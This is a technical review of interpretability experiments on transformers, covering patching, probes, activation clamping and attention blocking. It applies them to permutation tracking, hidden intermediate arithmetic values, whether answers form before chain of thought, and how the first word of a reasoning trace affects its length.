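A *parity-associative* algorithm splits the problem into finding the parity and choosing among the orders that have it. Every permutation takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of the whole sequence depends only on how many of its instructions are odd. In the example, instructions 1, 2 and 4 are odd, while moving the last object to the front takes two swaps and is even. Three odd instructions give an odd result, which leaves BAC, ACB and CBA as the possible orders. The algorithm finds the parity in a few early layers, as a parallel algorithm would, and combines neighbours to work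 out which of the three orders is right.

### Restoring a prefix

Li and colleagues told these algorithms apart mainly by prefix patching. They ran a model on an original sequence and on a corrupted one that differed only in its first permutation. Then they ran the corrupted sequence again, replacing the states at positions 1 to k in one layer with those from the original run. They measured how far this moved the output back toward the original answer, on a scale from 0 (no change from the corrupted answer) to 1 (original answer fully restored).

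The result depends on how far the effect of the first permutation has spread. With the four instructions above and the associative algorithm, only position 1 differs before the first layer, so restoring it is enough. After that layer, position 2 holds the combined effect of instructions 1 and 2, including the corrupted one. Later layers read it from there, so both positions have to be restored. After the second layer, the final position holds the combined effect of all four instructions, and only restoring all four positions helps.

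With eight permutations, the smallest k that restores the original answer differs clearly between the algorithms, as the table shows. The table assumes that the parallel algorithm and the parity part of the parity-associative algorithm finish in the first layer.

| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
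| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, both answers have the same parity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, the answers have opposite parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The parity-associative algorithm has two rows because its result depends on the corruption. In the four-instruction example, if the corrupted sequence starts with "swap the last two objects", the final order is ACB, which is odd, like BAC. The parity stored at the last position is still right, so the restored prefix only has to supply the rest of the information about the order, and the pattern is the same as for the associative algorithm. If the corrupted sequence instead starts with "leave everything in place", the final order is ABC, which is even. Once the last position has stored that parity, restoring a shorter prefix can't correct it, and the model outputs an order with the wrong parity.

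The parity-associative algorithm produces a region with about 50% restoration, where the prefix restores everything except the parity, next to a region with 100%. These figures are averages over corruptions that change the parity and corruptions that preserve it, so the 50% varies with the mix of pairs. When a random permutation of three objects is replaced with a different one, two of the five alternatives have the same parity. For five objects, 59 of 119 do. An intermediate value in a patching experiment can therefore be an average of complete successes and complete failures. Plotting the pairs separately by parity, as Li and colleagues also did, shows whether it is such an average or partial restoration within individual pairs.

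### What the trained models learned

Every model that learned the task showed a clear associative or parity-associative pattern, both with three objects and with five. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different algorithms.

Deleting single positions gave matching results. In the early layers, zeroing the state at almost any one position did great damage. In later layers, the positions that mattered were spaced further and further apart, and by the last layers no single earlier position mattered. One would expect this pattern if the model keeps merging neighbours into fewer and fewer partial results. The deletions also test positions that the main experiment leaves out, because that experiment corrupts only the first permutation and so traces only that permutation's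 route.

Probes provided a separate check. If a model uses the associative algorithm, a probe for the current order should succeed at the first 32 of 100 positions after layer 5, the first 64 after layer 6 and all 100 after layer 7. A sequential algorithm would have covered only eight positions after layer 7. In models of both types, the probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth.

A probe for parity succeeded from early layers on in parity-associative models, but in associative models it succeeded only in the last layer or not at all. With three objects, parity-associative models also had an intermediate stage, starting around the second layer, in which the probe for the order gave the right answer a probability of one third. Three orders share each parity, so this is the probability expected if the activations encoded the parity and nothing else about the order.

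The prefix patching placed the parity computation slightly later, around layers 3 to 5. The two estimates need not conflict, because a probe can succeed as soon as the last position has the information, while patching continues to have an effect as long as later layers still use the earlier positions.

Attention patterns were consistent with this division. Some early heads in parity-associative models attended almost only to odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest such head gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative models did so at more than 6% of lengths.

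It is surprising that any of these models learned parity over 100 tokens, since training on PARITY often fails. They probably succeeded partly because they had to output the order after every token, so each long sequence also contained short, easy cases.

The choice of algorithm depended much more on the model's architecture and starting point than on its size. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, with or without earlier training on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer the choice:

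- Models first trained to predict tokens in documents with artificial "topics", in which some permutations were more common than others, always became associative.
- Models first trained to predict only the parity became parity-associative, even Pythia models that would otherwise have gone the other way.
- Training first on random tokens made no difference, and neither did starting with short sequences.

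The difference is visible early in training. Parity-associative models first learn the parity over the whole length and then the order, while associative models improve on both together. The difference also affects performance on longer sequences, where associative models generally processed more permutations before their accuracy fell below 98%. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct over longer sequences than the order did.

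Li and colleagues say that matching one of these patterns is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model runs the corresponding algorithm, and that the actual mechanism is probably more complicated. They also leave open whether models use these methods to follow situations described in ordinary language.

### What a copied intermediate result would look like

In the permutation task, a model can reach high accuracy only by combining all the tokens, but prefix patching shows only where the first permutation's influence is, not what form it takes. In the line-breaking study, the analysis of the weights shows what each head contributes to the count, but a model could do fairly well without adding up any lengths, so accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model combines them.

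Both also contain heads that look like copying heads. In associative models, Li and colleagues drew only the attention weights above 0.95 and still found a tree of connections leading to the final position. Measured by attention weights alone, a head with a weight of 0.95 on one position has an effective number of sources of at most 1.1. In the associative algorithm, such a head copies a partial result from an earlier position, and the model then aggregates by merging it with the partial result already held at the current position. Seven layers of these merges can combine 100 tokens, even though each head copies from only one position.

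Prefix patching can't distinguish a partial result from a copied instruction. If position 4 held only a copy of instruction 1 after two layers, relayed through position 2, the smallest prefix that restores the answer would still be 1, then 2, then 4, as in the associative algorithm. Such copying is unlikely, because the probes detect the complete order at the positions where it should be ready.

A more direct test would use two beginnings that have the same combined effect. "Swap the first two, then swap the last two" turns ABC into BCA, and so does "leave everything in place, then move the first object to the end". The test would take the state at position 2 after the first layer from a run with the second beginning and put it into a run on the original four instructions. If that state supplies only the combined effect, the answer would stay BAC. If it supplies a copy of instruction 1, that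 copy would now be "leave everything in place", so the model would apply only the original instructions 2 to 4 and answer ABC.

In the line-breaking task, the model might copy an intermediate result, the length of the previous line, which is stored at that line's newline. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model determines the width after seeing several lines. It might use the longest line, or an average that favours recent ones. An experiment could change the length stored at the last newline. If the model's width then matched the new value completely, regardless of the earlier lines, the model would be copying that one result, even though the result is itself a sum over a whole line.

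Such a test must let the attention weights change, because a boundary head conveys the remaining distance through how strongly it attends to the newline. If the weights were frozen, as in the comma experiment, changing the line length encoded in the newline's key would not affect the head, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head doesn't use line length.

A model may also never compute the intermediate result that a probe is meant to detect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each number is, for example, the sum of the two before it, and hid some of the numbers. With the eighth number hidden, a model can compute the ninth as twice the seventh plus the sixth. Their analysis of attention suggests that the models use such formulas without first recovering the hidden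 number. A probe for the eighth number could therefore fail even if the model combines the earlier numbers correctly.

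## A digit from the question or a computed value: the minimal-pair tests

Researchers often test whether a language model has computed an intermediate value, such as the first of two sums in a word problem, by training a probe for it at the position where the answer begins. They take success as evidence that the model computed the value, and failure as evidence that it didn't. In the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, the independent researcher Shalev Merin (2026) tried this kind of probe on a digit that appears in the question, which the model doesn't need to compute. The probe mostly failed, although a more sensitive method found the digit at the same position.

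### A digit that ordinary probes miss

The experiments used two standard transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two looped transformers, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B. The looped models run the same layers up to four times, and the extra passes are meant to work like a hidden chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Each prompt contained four problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with only their final answers, followed by a new question and the word "Answer:".

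Shalev Merin trained a standard linear probe on the state at the last token of the prompt to predict the last digit of a number in the question. On kinds of question absent from its training data, the probe's accuracy was little better than the 0.10 expected from guessing.

To check whether the digit was there at all, Shalev Merin made ten copies of a question, differing only in that digit, so any two copies form a minimal pair. There were 137 such sets from 77 questions. The *minimal-pair probe* is the same classifier, but it works on each state minus the average state of its set.

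The subtraction helps because the question affects the state much more than the digit does. Suppose one number in the state is about 52 for a question on apples and about 17 for a question on trains, and that a final digit of 3 adds 0.4 while an 8 takes away 0.2. The apple question then gives 52.4 or 51.8, and the train question 17.4 or 16.8. A probe applied to an unfamiliar question can't determine how much of a value like 51.8 comes from the digit. Subtracting the average of each set leaves 0.4 for a 3 and −0.2 for an 8 in both questions.

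The table shows the accuracy of both probes. Ranges cover different layers or loops. The last column gives the accuracy of the best probe that is given one prompt at a time, trained on 5,249 questions for the two smaller models and 45,249 for the two larger ones.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe, more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 |
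| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 |

The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer tested in that model exceeded 0.29. For the larger models, the last doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 on GSM8K questions, so more data of this kind would probably not close the gap.

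The standard probe's accuracy depends on how varied the questions are. On bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", it read both numbers with an accuracy of 0.96 or better, because only the numbers changed from one prompt to the next.

A number needed to solve the problem also affects the right answer, so its trace at the last token might have been a partly computed answer. Shalev Merin therefore added an irrelevant sentence about the number of benches in a nearby park. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the last digit of that number at 0.96 to 1.00. When the sentence gave the benches a colour, the probe read the colour word at 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the irrelevant number almost never changed the first token of the model's answer. The trace must therefore be a copy of the token, and the model apparently makes such copies whether or not they are needed to solve the problem.

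Probe results at this position are therefore weak evidence either way. A probe may fail to find a value that is present, and a probe that successfully predicts a sum may be combining traces of the two numbers rather than reading a sum the model computed.

The digit is "present" only in a limited sense, however. The minimal-pair probe compares versions of the same question, so it can't decode the digit from a new prompt alone. The model's later layers also process one prompt at a time, and the digit may be as hard for them to use as it is for the standard probe.

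### The copy ceiling

Before concluding that a state holds a computed value, researchers have to rule out that the probe is computing it from copies of the inputs. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the state holds a separate copy of each. A linear probe can get x + y right in every case by adding the copies, but it can tell whether x + y is odd in at most three of the four cases, because no weighted sum of the copies puts 01 and 10 on one side of a threshold and 00 and 11 on the other. A linear probe that gets all four right must therefore be using something other than separate copies.

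Shalev Merin uses the term *copy ceiling* for the best score a probe can get from copies of the input digits alone. It extends the copy baseline from one early token to all the inputs together. To measure it, one trains the same kind of probe on a plain list of the input digits instead of the model's state. If the probe on the model's state scores above the ceiling, this shows that the state combines the inputs in some way.

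The example also shows why the probes target a remainder rather than the sum itself. Most of the experiments use the remainder after division by 5. The last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, is less suitable because x + y and x − y are always both odd or both even. A state that held only this parity would help a probe predict the last digit of either one.

A probe could beat the ceiling even if the model never added the inputs. A state could hold an arbitrary code for each pair, with unrelated codes for (4, 3) and (4, 2), and the probe could read the sum, the difference or any other function of the pair from that code.

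### Swapping the operation

If the model computes the answer, its state should change when the problem requires a different operation. Shalev Merin wrote problems in two versions that differ only in the operation, for example "gave her 3 more stickers" and "took 3 of her stickers". The sum should be more prominent in the state for the first version, and the difference for the second.

To measure how prominent the sum and the difference are in the states, we remove everything that copies of the inputs can predict, then calculate the share of the remaining variance that each explains. The table gives invented figures for two hypothetical models.

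| Model | Problem | Share for x + y | Share for x − y | Needed minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the operation | plus | 10% | 4% | +6 |
| Follows the operation | minus | 5% | 9% | +4 |
| Always prefers sums | plus | 10% | 4% | +6 |
| Always prefers sums | minus | 10% | 4% | −6 |

Averaging the last column cancels out a fixed preference, leaving +5 for the first model and 0 for the second. The state counts as following the operation if both entries are positive and their average is at least 0.30 times the average share of the needed value. For the first model, the needed values have shares of 10% and 9%, which average 9.5%, so the ratio is 5/9.5, or 0.53.

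This is the second version of the test. The first compared how accurately probes read the sum and the difference, and it failed when Shalev Merin tried it on a case with a known answer. Merin used Qwen2.5-7B and two-step problems such as A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2, for which the model writes "B = 5, A = 6". The model gets B right in 91% of prompts, so its state one token before it writes the 5 should contain the sum. Yet the two probe accuracies differed by only 0.017 on average, too little to pass.

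Probe accuracy could not distinguish one function of the two digits from another at that position, because the probes could read even random functions of the digits with an accuracy of 0.99 or better. Suppose the sum shifts the state by 3 units, the difference shifts it by 0.1, and the noise is only 0.01. A probe would read both perfectly, although the sum accounts for 900 times as much variance as the difference. Measuring each one's share of the variance reveals this gap, which probe accuracy misses.

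Shalev Merin had already used the first version of the test on a disputed case, the re-test described below, before that version failed this check. At one position, the test had indicated that the state did not follow the operation. That result is unsupported, because the test can't detect a sum the model is about to write. A null result is credible only if the same test has succeeded in a comparable case where the value is known to be present (a positive control).

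Shalev Merin settled the details of the new version before trying it on new controls. It passed on the second step of the same kind of problem in Qwen2.5-7B, with a ratio of 0.65, and on the first step in Mistral-7B, with a ratio of 0.48. Mistral was a late replacement for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 78% of its problems, short of the required 80%. The new version already gives an unclear result three tokens before the model writes the value, so an unclear result further back in the text doesn't mean that the value is absent.

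### A bar set on synthetic mixtures

The threshold of 0.30 comes from artificial data. Shalev Merin generated states that contain copies of the inputs and one arbitrary mixture of them, but no sum or difference. One kind of mixture assigns each digit a random number and multiplies the two random numbers. If 4 gets 0.7 and 3 gets −1.2, the state for the pair (4, 3) contains −0.84. This product depends on both digits without adding them, but such products can correlate by chance with the sum on plus problems and with the difference on minus problems.

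The largest ratio in 420 artificial datasets was 0.19. Multiplying it by 1.5 and rounding up gives a bar of 0.30. None of 420 new datasets passed this bar, although one of 270 passed a recalibrated bar in a later experiment. The artificial data include only five kinds of mixture, and a real model could combine its inputs in another way that imitates a sum better.

The calibration matters because artificial states with no sum in them scored up to 0.14 on the first version of the test, where the fixed passing threshold was 0.05. On the same version, Ouro-1.4B scored 0.157 on two-step word problems.

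### Clamping a value without its copy

The tests so far concern what a state contains. Shalev Merin tests whether the model uses the value by clamping, a form of activation patching that replaces the state only along the few directions in which it varies with the value. The replacement comes from a partner problem. If the model uses the value, the output should change to the one the partner's value implies.

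The directions for a computed value usually overlap with those for the copied inputs. Suppose the copy of a digit lies along the direction (1, 0) and the computed value along (0.8, 0.6). Moving the state one unit along the second direction also moves it 0.8 units along the first. If the output then changes, the model may have responded to the altered copy. Projecting out the copy removes this confound by clamping only the part of (0.8, 0.6) at right angles to (1, 0). That part, (0, 0.6), has 36% of the original squared length, so the projection can also make the clamp much weaker.

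Every clamp has two controls. The first replaces the whole state, and if this doesn't change the output, the test can't be scored. The second uses random directions to measure how often the output changes by chance. A value counts as used if the clamp succeeds in at least 10 more pairs per hundred than the random directions do, and as unused if the upper end of the confidence interval for this gain is below 2 pairs per hundred. Any other result is unclear.

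In the problems with A and B, clamping B one token before it was written made the model write the partner's B in 61% of pairs. Clamping B at the written digit changed A, four tokens later, in 81%. Random directions had no effect. These two controls were almost certain to succeed, though, because B was either the next token or the current one.

### A country the model never writes

A harder control needs a value that the model uses but never writes. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To find the capital, the model first has to identify the country, which doesn't appear in the text. The test covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model answered correctly for every city.

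The table shows how often the answer changed to the capital of the partner city's country. The interventions covered layers 8, 12 and 16 at both positions.

| | Last token of the city's name | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the country | 0.94–0.96 from layer 8 | 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 |
| Whole state replaced | 85% | 0% |
| Country clamped, copy of the name projected out | 79% | 0% |
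| Copy of the name clamped | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions clamped | 0% | 0% |

A probe would give nearly the same result at both positions, but only the country at the city's token affects the answer. The copy of the name has no effect at either position. This was worth checking, since the name's tokens alone are enough to guess the country for 38% of the cities, presumably because some spellings are typical of particular countries.

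Clamping at the last token has no effect, but this result adds little by itself because even replacing the whole state there does nothing in those layers. It does show that this clamp doesn't create a false effect, as an intervention can when it pushes the state along a direction the model doesn't normally use. The information the model needs seems to move from the city's token to the last token in later layers. By layer 24, replacing the state at the city's token no longer changes the answer, while replacing the state at the last token always does.

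In this example, the model computes the country, since the tokens of the name don't contain it, but it doesn't aggregate, because it uses only a single name. By the definitions used here, a later position that receives the country is copying it.

The control is also easy, because the signal was strong and projecting out the copy left 99% of the country's directions intact. It doesn't show that the clamp would detect a faint value whose code overlaps heavily with the inputs.

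### Present but unused

Shalev Merin also trained five small transformers on a task that depends on a value not written in the prompt. Each prompt gives two numbers to add or subtract, then six filler tokens, then a third number. To get the answer, the model must convert the first result using a fixed scrambled list, then add the third number. All arithmetic is modulo 23. A separate search for the directions that control the answer had located the first result at the semicolon before the fillers, eight tokens before the answer.

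The clamp agreed with the search in all five models. The operation swap passed at the semicolon, but it also passed at every other position tested, including the fillers, where neither the search nor the clamp found any use of the value. Probes could read the result at those positions too, so most of the passes were probably correct that the value was present, but a pass does not show that the model uses it.

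This matters for the looped model Ouro-1.4B, which was given problems such as "Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. How many are left?" The model writes only the answer, 47. Shalev Merin examined the model's state at the "4", just before it writes the "7", to see whether that state contains the last digit of the first sum, 60.

The swap gave a ratio of 0.63, twice the threshold, but the effect is tiny in absolute terms. On addition problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and the difference explained 0.4%. On subtraction problems, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%.

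Clamping the first sum changed the written digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. Under the rules, this result counts as unclear. The test may not even be detecting the first sum. Since 60 is also 47 + 13, a model that found the answer, 47, some other way and then combined it with a copy of the 13 would have the same number in its state. No choice of probe label can distinguish the two explanations, because both give the same digit for every problem.

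Shalev Merin also looked for a running total at the end of the sentence that gives the second number, before the model has read the 13. Replacing the whole state at every token after the number, up to the end of the sentence, changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the state at the number changed it in 91%. The model evidently takes the second number from that number's own token, so this test can't show whether a total forms at the end of the sentence.

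### Sub-answers before the chain of thought

The most consequential application concerns a published claim about when models compute their answers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, asked whether a model settles its answer before or after its chain of thought begins. Kudo, Aoki and Kuribayashi (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, conclude that models compute the sub-answers and the answer while they write the chain, and have not derived an answer when they have only read the input. On this view, the written chain faithfully reflects the model's internal computation.

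They used probes at every position and layer, and took 90% accuracy as the threshold for saying that a model had the value. Before the chain, the probes recovered the sub-answer with 51% accuracy and the answer with 18%. Within the chain, they recovered both with 95 to 100% accuracy. In patching experiments, the input part of the text barely affected the chain.

Shalev Merin re-tested the claim in Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step problems, such as A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2, where B is the sub-answer. Before the chain, the probes reached 64% accuracy for B and 32% for A, somewhat better than in the original study. But the 90% threshold is hard to justify, because even a digit that had simply been copied would count as missing. At the last token of the prompt, the same kind of probe read the first digit of B's equation with only 59% accuracy, although minimal pairs read it perfectly there.

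Weaker tests would have suggested that the model computes B early. The state exceeded the copy ceiling at every position tested, by 0.12 to 0.38. When the model wrote a short chain ("B = 5, A = 6"), clamping B at the end of its equation without projecting out the copy changed the written B in 30% of pairs. With the copy projected out, the rate fell to 2%, while clamping only the copied digit changed the written B in 96% of pairs. So when the model writes the chain, it takes the digits from the equation and adds them when it needs the sum.

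In the original format, the chain first restates B's equation, so the model can work from the restated text. Replacing the whole state at either of two positions before the chain, from layer 12 on, changed the written B in none of 40 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. The operation swap gave unclear results at all positions, and Shalev Merin concludes that these tests can't settle whether the model holds B before it writes a chain.

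### Direct answers and pairs with equal answers

Kudo and colleagues also had models answer without a chain of thought, which allows stronger tests. The model can't write B down, so it must either compute B internally or reach the answer without it. Qwen2.5-7B got 69% of these problems right.

The first clamp for direct answers was nearly useless because it kept only 35 to 54% of B's directions. Within a set of problems that share the first number, B determines A, so one has to project out the answer's directions as well as the copy's. In the small transformers, a clamp that kept 26 to 44% of a value known to be in use detected it in only three of five models. In a fourth, the rules classified the value as unused, although the same clamp without the projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs. When the projection left at least 55%, the clamp detected the value in all five. Clamping B's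 remaining directions changed a direct answer in only 1 to 3% of pairs, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use B.

Shalev Merin then chose pairs of problems with the same answer, which makes it unnecessary to project the answer out. For example:

- The original problem is A = 1 + B with B = 3 + 2, so B is 5 and A is 6.
- Its partner is A = 2 + B with B = 2 + 2, so B is 4 and A is 6.

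If the model carries B forward on its own, putting the partner's B into the original run should give 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem has 5 as its answer, so the result would point to B specifically.

In pairs of this type that differed in the last digit of B's equation, 85% of B's directions remained after the projection. Clamping these directions at the end of the equation gave the predicted answer in 4% of pairs, a result that is again unclear. Clamping the copied digit gave the predicted answer in 88% of pairs.

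### Replacing every position in between

The last two experiments avoid having to choose directions by replacing whole states. Five tokens stand between the end of B's equation and the token just before the answer digit. They are a semicolon, the letter of the variable being asked about, a question mark, the letter again and an equals sign. If any of them relayed B, replacing the states at all five positions in every layer should carry the partner's B into the original run.

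The table shows how often the answer changed to the predicted one, with 1,000 pairs in each column. The pairs differ in either the first or the second digit of B's equation. As a control, Shalev Merin instead replaced the state at the digit that differs.

| States replaced, in every layer | Equal answers, first digit differs | Equal answers, second digit differs | Different answers, first digit differs | Different answers, second digit differs |
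|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tokens in between | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| The digit that differs | 90% | 88% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| The last equals sign only | not tested | not tested | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| The other four tokens | not tested | not tested | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The first two columns show that the model doesn't carry B past its equation as a separate value, at least in problems it answers correctly. This null result is credible because, in the control, the same kind of intervention on the digit itself changes the answer in about nine out of ten pairs.

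Pairs with equal answers cannot show whether the equals sign already held the finished answer, because replacing a 6 with a 6 would change nothing. Shalev Merin noticed this only after a review of the draft, and added pairs with the same first number and different answers. In the example, the new partner is A = 1 + B with B = 2 + 2, so its answer is 5. Anything carried through the five tokens, whether B, a copied digit or the finished answer, should turn the 6 into a 5. The 6 became a 5 in about 8% of pairs, which is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold that Shalev Merin had set for a positive result.

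The lower rows show that most of the 8% comes from the equals sign just before the answer. This breakdown was not planned, and it leaves open whether the equals sign holds the answer or only copies of the digits that the model later combines with the first number. Whether the result contradicts Kudo and colleagues also depends on where the input ends and the output begins. They count the final "A =" as output, and under that definition even this weak early answer fits their conclusion.

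The model could also hold B at the second digit of its equation, since that position can attend to the first digit. In pairs that differ only in the first digit of the equation, replacing the state at the second digit gave the predicted answer in 6 or 7% of cases. So the model may sometimes form B there, but most direct answers don't depend on it.

The timing suggests that the model gathers the digits from their own tokens and combines them in one late step. Replacing the state at the digit that differs still gave the predicted answer in 40 to 70% of pairs after layer 22 of 28, but in 3% or less after layer 23. After layer 23, replacing the state at the token just before the answer gave the partner's answer in 76% or 95% of pairs, depending on which digit differed. This would be aggregation with hardly any relay, and it need not involve a separate sub-answer. With single-digit numbers, the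 model may have memorised the answer for each combination of three digits.

These results support Kudo and colleagues on direct answers, but they cover only one of the nine models in the original study and one level of difficulty, with single digits whose sum is at most 7. We can't infer much from them about longer problems, where a model that never formed a sub-answer would have to memorise far more combinations.

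### Models that do hold values in between

In other settings, the tokens between question and answer do hold intermediate values. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, the filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, from 31% to 61%.

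To test whether the filler carries anything, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values at a hundred dots with those from a partner problem. The model then gave the partner's answer in 13% of pairs when the intermediate value was a fact it had to recall, such as the age at which Mozart died, and in 6.4% when it had to compute the value from the equations. The replacement affected far more problems than those where the answer changed. In the equations, the partner's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Shalev Merin counted only complete changes of answer, and might have found weaker influence through the five tokens by looking at ranks too.

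In both experiments, the two problems had different answers, so the results could come from a finished answer stored at the dots rather than an intermediate value. A further experiment makes that less likely. The model had to add two recalled facts, and the sum became readable only just before the answer. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the shift in rank that came from transplanting the whole filler. Pairs of problems with the same answer would test directly whether a stored answer explains the results.

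Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso conclude in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write a chain of thought. This appears to conflict with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. Part of their evidence comes from a linear probe at the last token before the chain. The probe might be detecting features of the question that correlate with the answer, but Cox and colleagues also steered the model's activations.

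## The first word of a reasoning trace: replacing one token and keeping the rest

The first word of a model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, predicts how long the trace will be. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that the shortest traces begin with "To" or "First" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing a model to begin with "To" cut the number of tokens by a factor of 4.4, so the word affects the length and isn't just a sign of an easy question.

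The first word of a reasoning trace could affect what comes later in two ways. It may steer the text that follows, so that "Okay" leads to a chatty style with a lot of rechecking, and then stop mattering once that text exists. Or later positions may keep using the first word, which would be a form of copying. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by changing the first word after the model had written the rest.

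### Exchanging the word after 200 tokens

The experiments used three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. Two are based on Qwen and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third is based on Llama and has 8 billion. The main questions were 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 500 harder problems from MATH-500.

Liu and colleagues first forced each trace to start with one of the four words and let the model continue freely. They then cut the trace after 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens, replaced only the first word, and had the model continue the edited text three times. For comparison, they averaged the rest of the original trace and two new continuations of the unedited text. They stopped any trace that reached 8,192 tokens and recorded that as its length.

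The table gives the average number of tokens still to come after the first 200. The edited columns average the two replacement words.

| Questions | Model | "Okay" or "Alright", unedited | Changed to "To" or "First" | "To" or "First", unedited | Changed to "Okay" or "Alright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 472 | 48 | 503 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 415 | 43 | 69 |
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 1,348 | 674 | 47 | 215 |
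| MATH-500 | Qwen-1.5B | 3,343 | 2,101 | 266 | 2,250 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-7B | 2,796 | 2,069 | 240 | 1,089 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-8B | 3,101 | 2,354 | 278 | 1,913 |

Changing the first word still affected the length of the trace when the next 199 tokens were kept, so the word does not work only through the early text. The effect does fade as more tokens are kept. In Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, changing the word to "To" cut the remaining length to 17% of the original when the rest of the first 50 tokens were kept, and to 29% when the rest of the first 200 were kept. The effect was smaller on two other datasets. At 200 tokens, a word associated with short traces shortened the remaining text by 5 to 13% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and by 15 to 42% on FOLIO, a set of logic questions.

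The two right-hand columns need more caution. Only traces with at least 200 tokens qualify, and few GSM8K traces that start with "To" or "First" are that long. For Qwen-1.5B, they came from 165 of the 500 questions, and the model had nearly finished. The figures are also means, so the rise from 48 to 503 could occur if about 6% of the continuations ran to the limit and the rest stayed the same. Accuracy rose slightly, which is evidence against this because unfinished traces count as wrong. But the traces that reached the limit could have been on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

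The edited text is also odd. One GSM8K trace about goldfish sales begins "Okay, so I need to figure out", which the edit turns into "First, so I need to figure out" or, with "To", the ungrammatical "To, so I need to figure out". If this oddness alone made the model write less, the opposite exchange should also shorten traces, but it lengthens them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most about 3 points when the exchange after 200 tokens shortened the trace. Exchanging "Okay" for "Alright" would be a useful control, since it changes the token but shouldn't change the length much.

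### The word against the text

The same data show how much the other tokens matter. After 50 tokens nearly every trace qualifies, so the two directions are easier to compare. These are the GSM8K averages, where "long" means "Okay" or "Alright" and "short" means "To" or "First".

| Model | Long word, its own text | Short word, text from a long-word trace | Long word, text from a short-word trace | Short word, its own text |
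|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,609 | 309 | 740 | 118 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,139 | 360 | 181 | 120 |
| Llama-8B | 1,504 | 574 | 289 | 108 |

In Qwen-1.5B, the first word has more effect than the 49 tokens after it: a first word associated with long traces, followed by text from a short trace, gives more remaining tokens than the reverse. In the other two models, the 49 tokens matter more. On MATH-500, the first word again has more effect in Qwen-1.5B, and the two are about equal in the other models. Part of the text's effect comes from progress, because a terse trace is further through the problem after 50 tokens. The remaining length therefore depends on many tokens rather than the first word alone, though that word has far more than an equal share of the influence.

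### Finding the positions where the word matters

To find out where this influence acts, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions under two first words, with all the other tokens the same. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, then

J = ½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(q, m)

where KL(p, m) is the sum of p·log(p/m) over all possible next tokens. J is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose the model is choosing between "Wait" and "Therefore", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after "Okay" but 0.1 and 0.9 after "First". With natural logarithms, J is then about 0.10.

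The 10% of positions with the highest J account for 69 to 82% of total J. They are more common early in the trace but also occur much later. They tend to give the first word more attention, although the rank correlation between J and that attention is only 0.25 to 0.38 after adjusting for position.

Some of this concentration would arise with any edit. In the middle of a number or a stock phrase, the next token is almost certain, so no change to the first word can make much difference there. A high J may partly reflect that several next tokens are plausible at that position.

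### Blocking attention to the first word

Next, Liu and colleagues let the models write whole traces and blocked attention to the first word wherever J exceeded a threshold of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They applied the block in every layer and head before the softmax, so the remaining attention weights increased to sum to 1. On GSM8K and MATH-500, they report that this reduced the length gap between traces starting with "Okay" and "First" by 51 to 96%.

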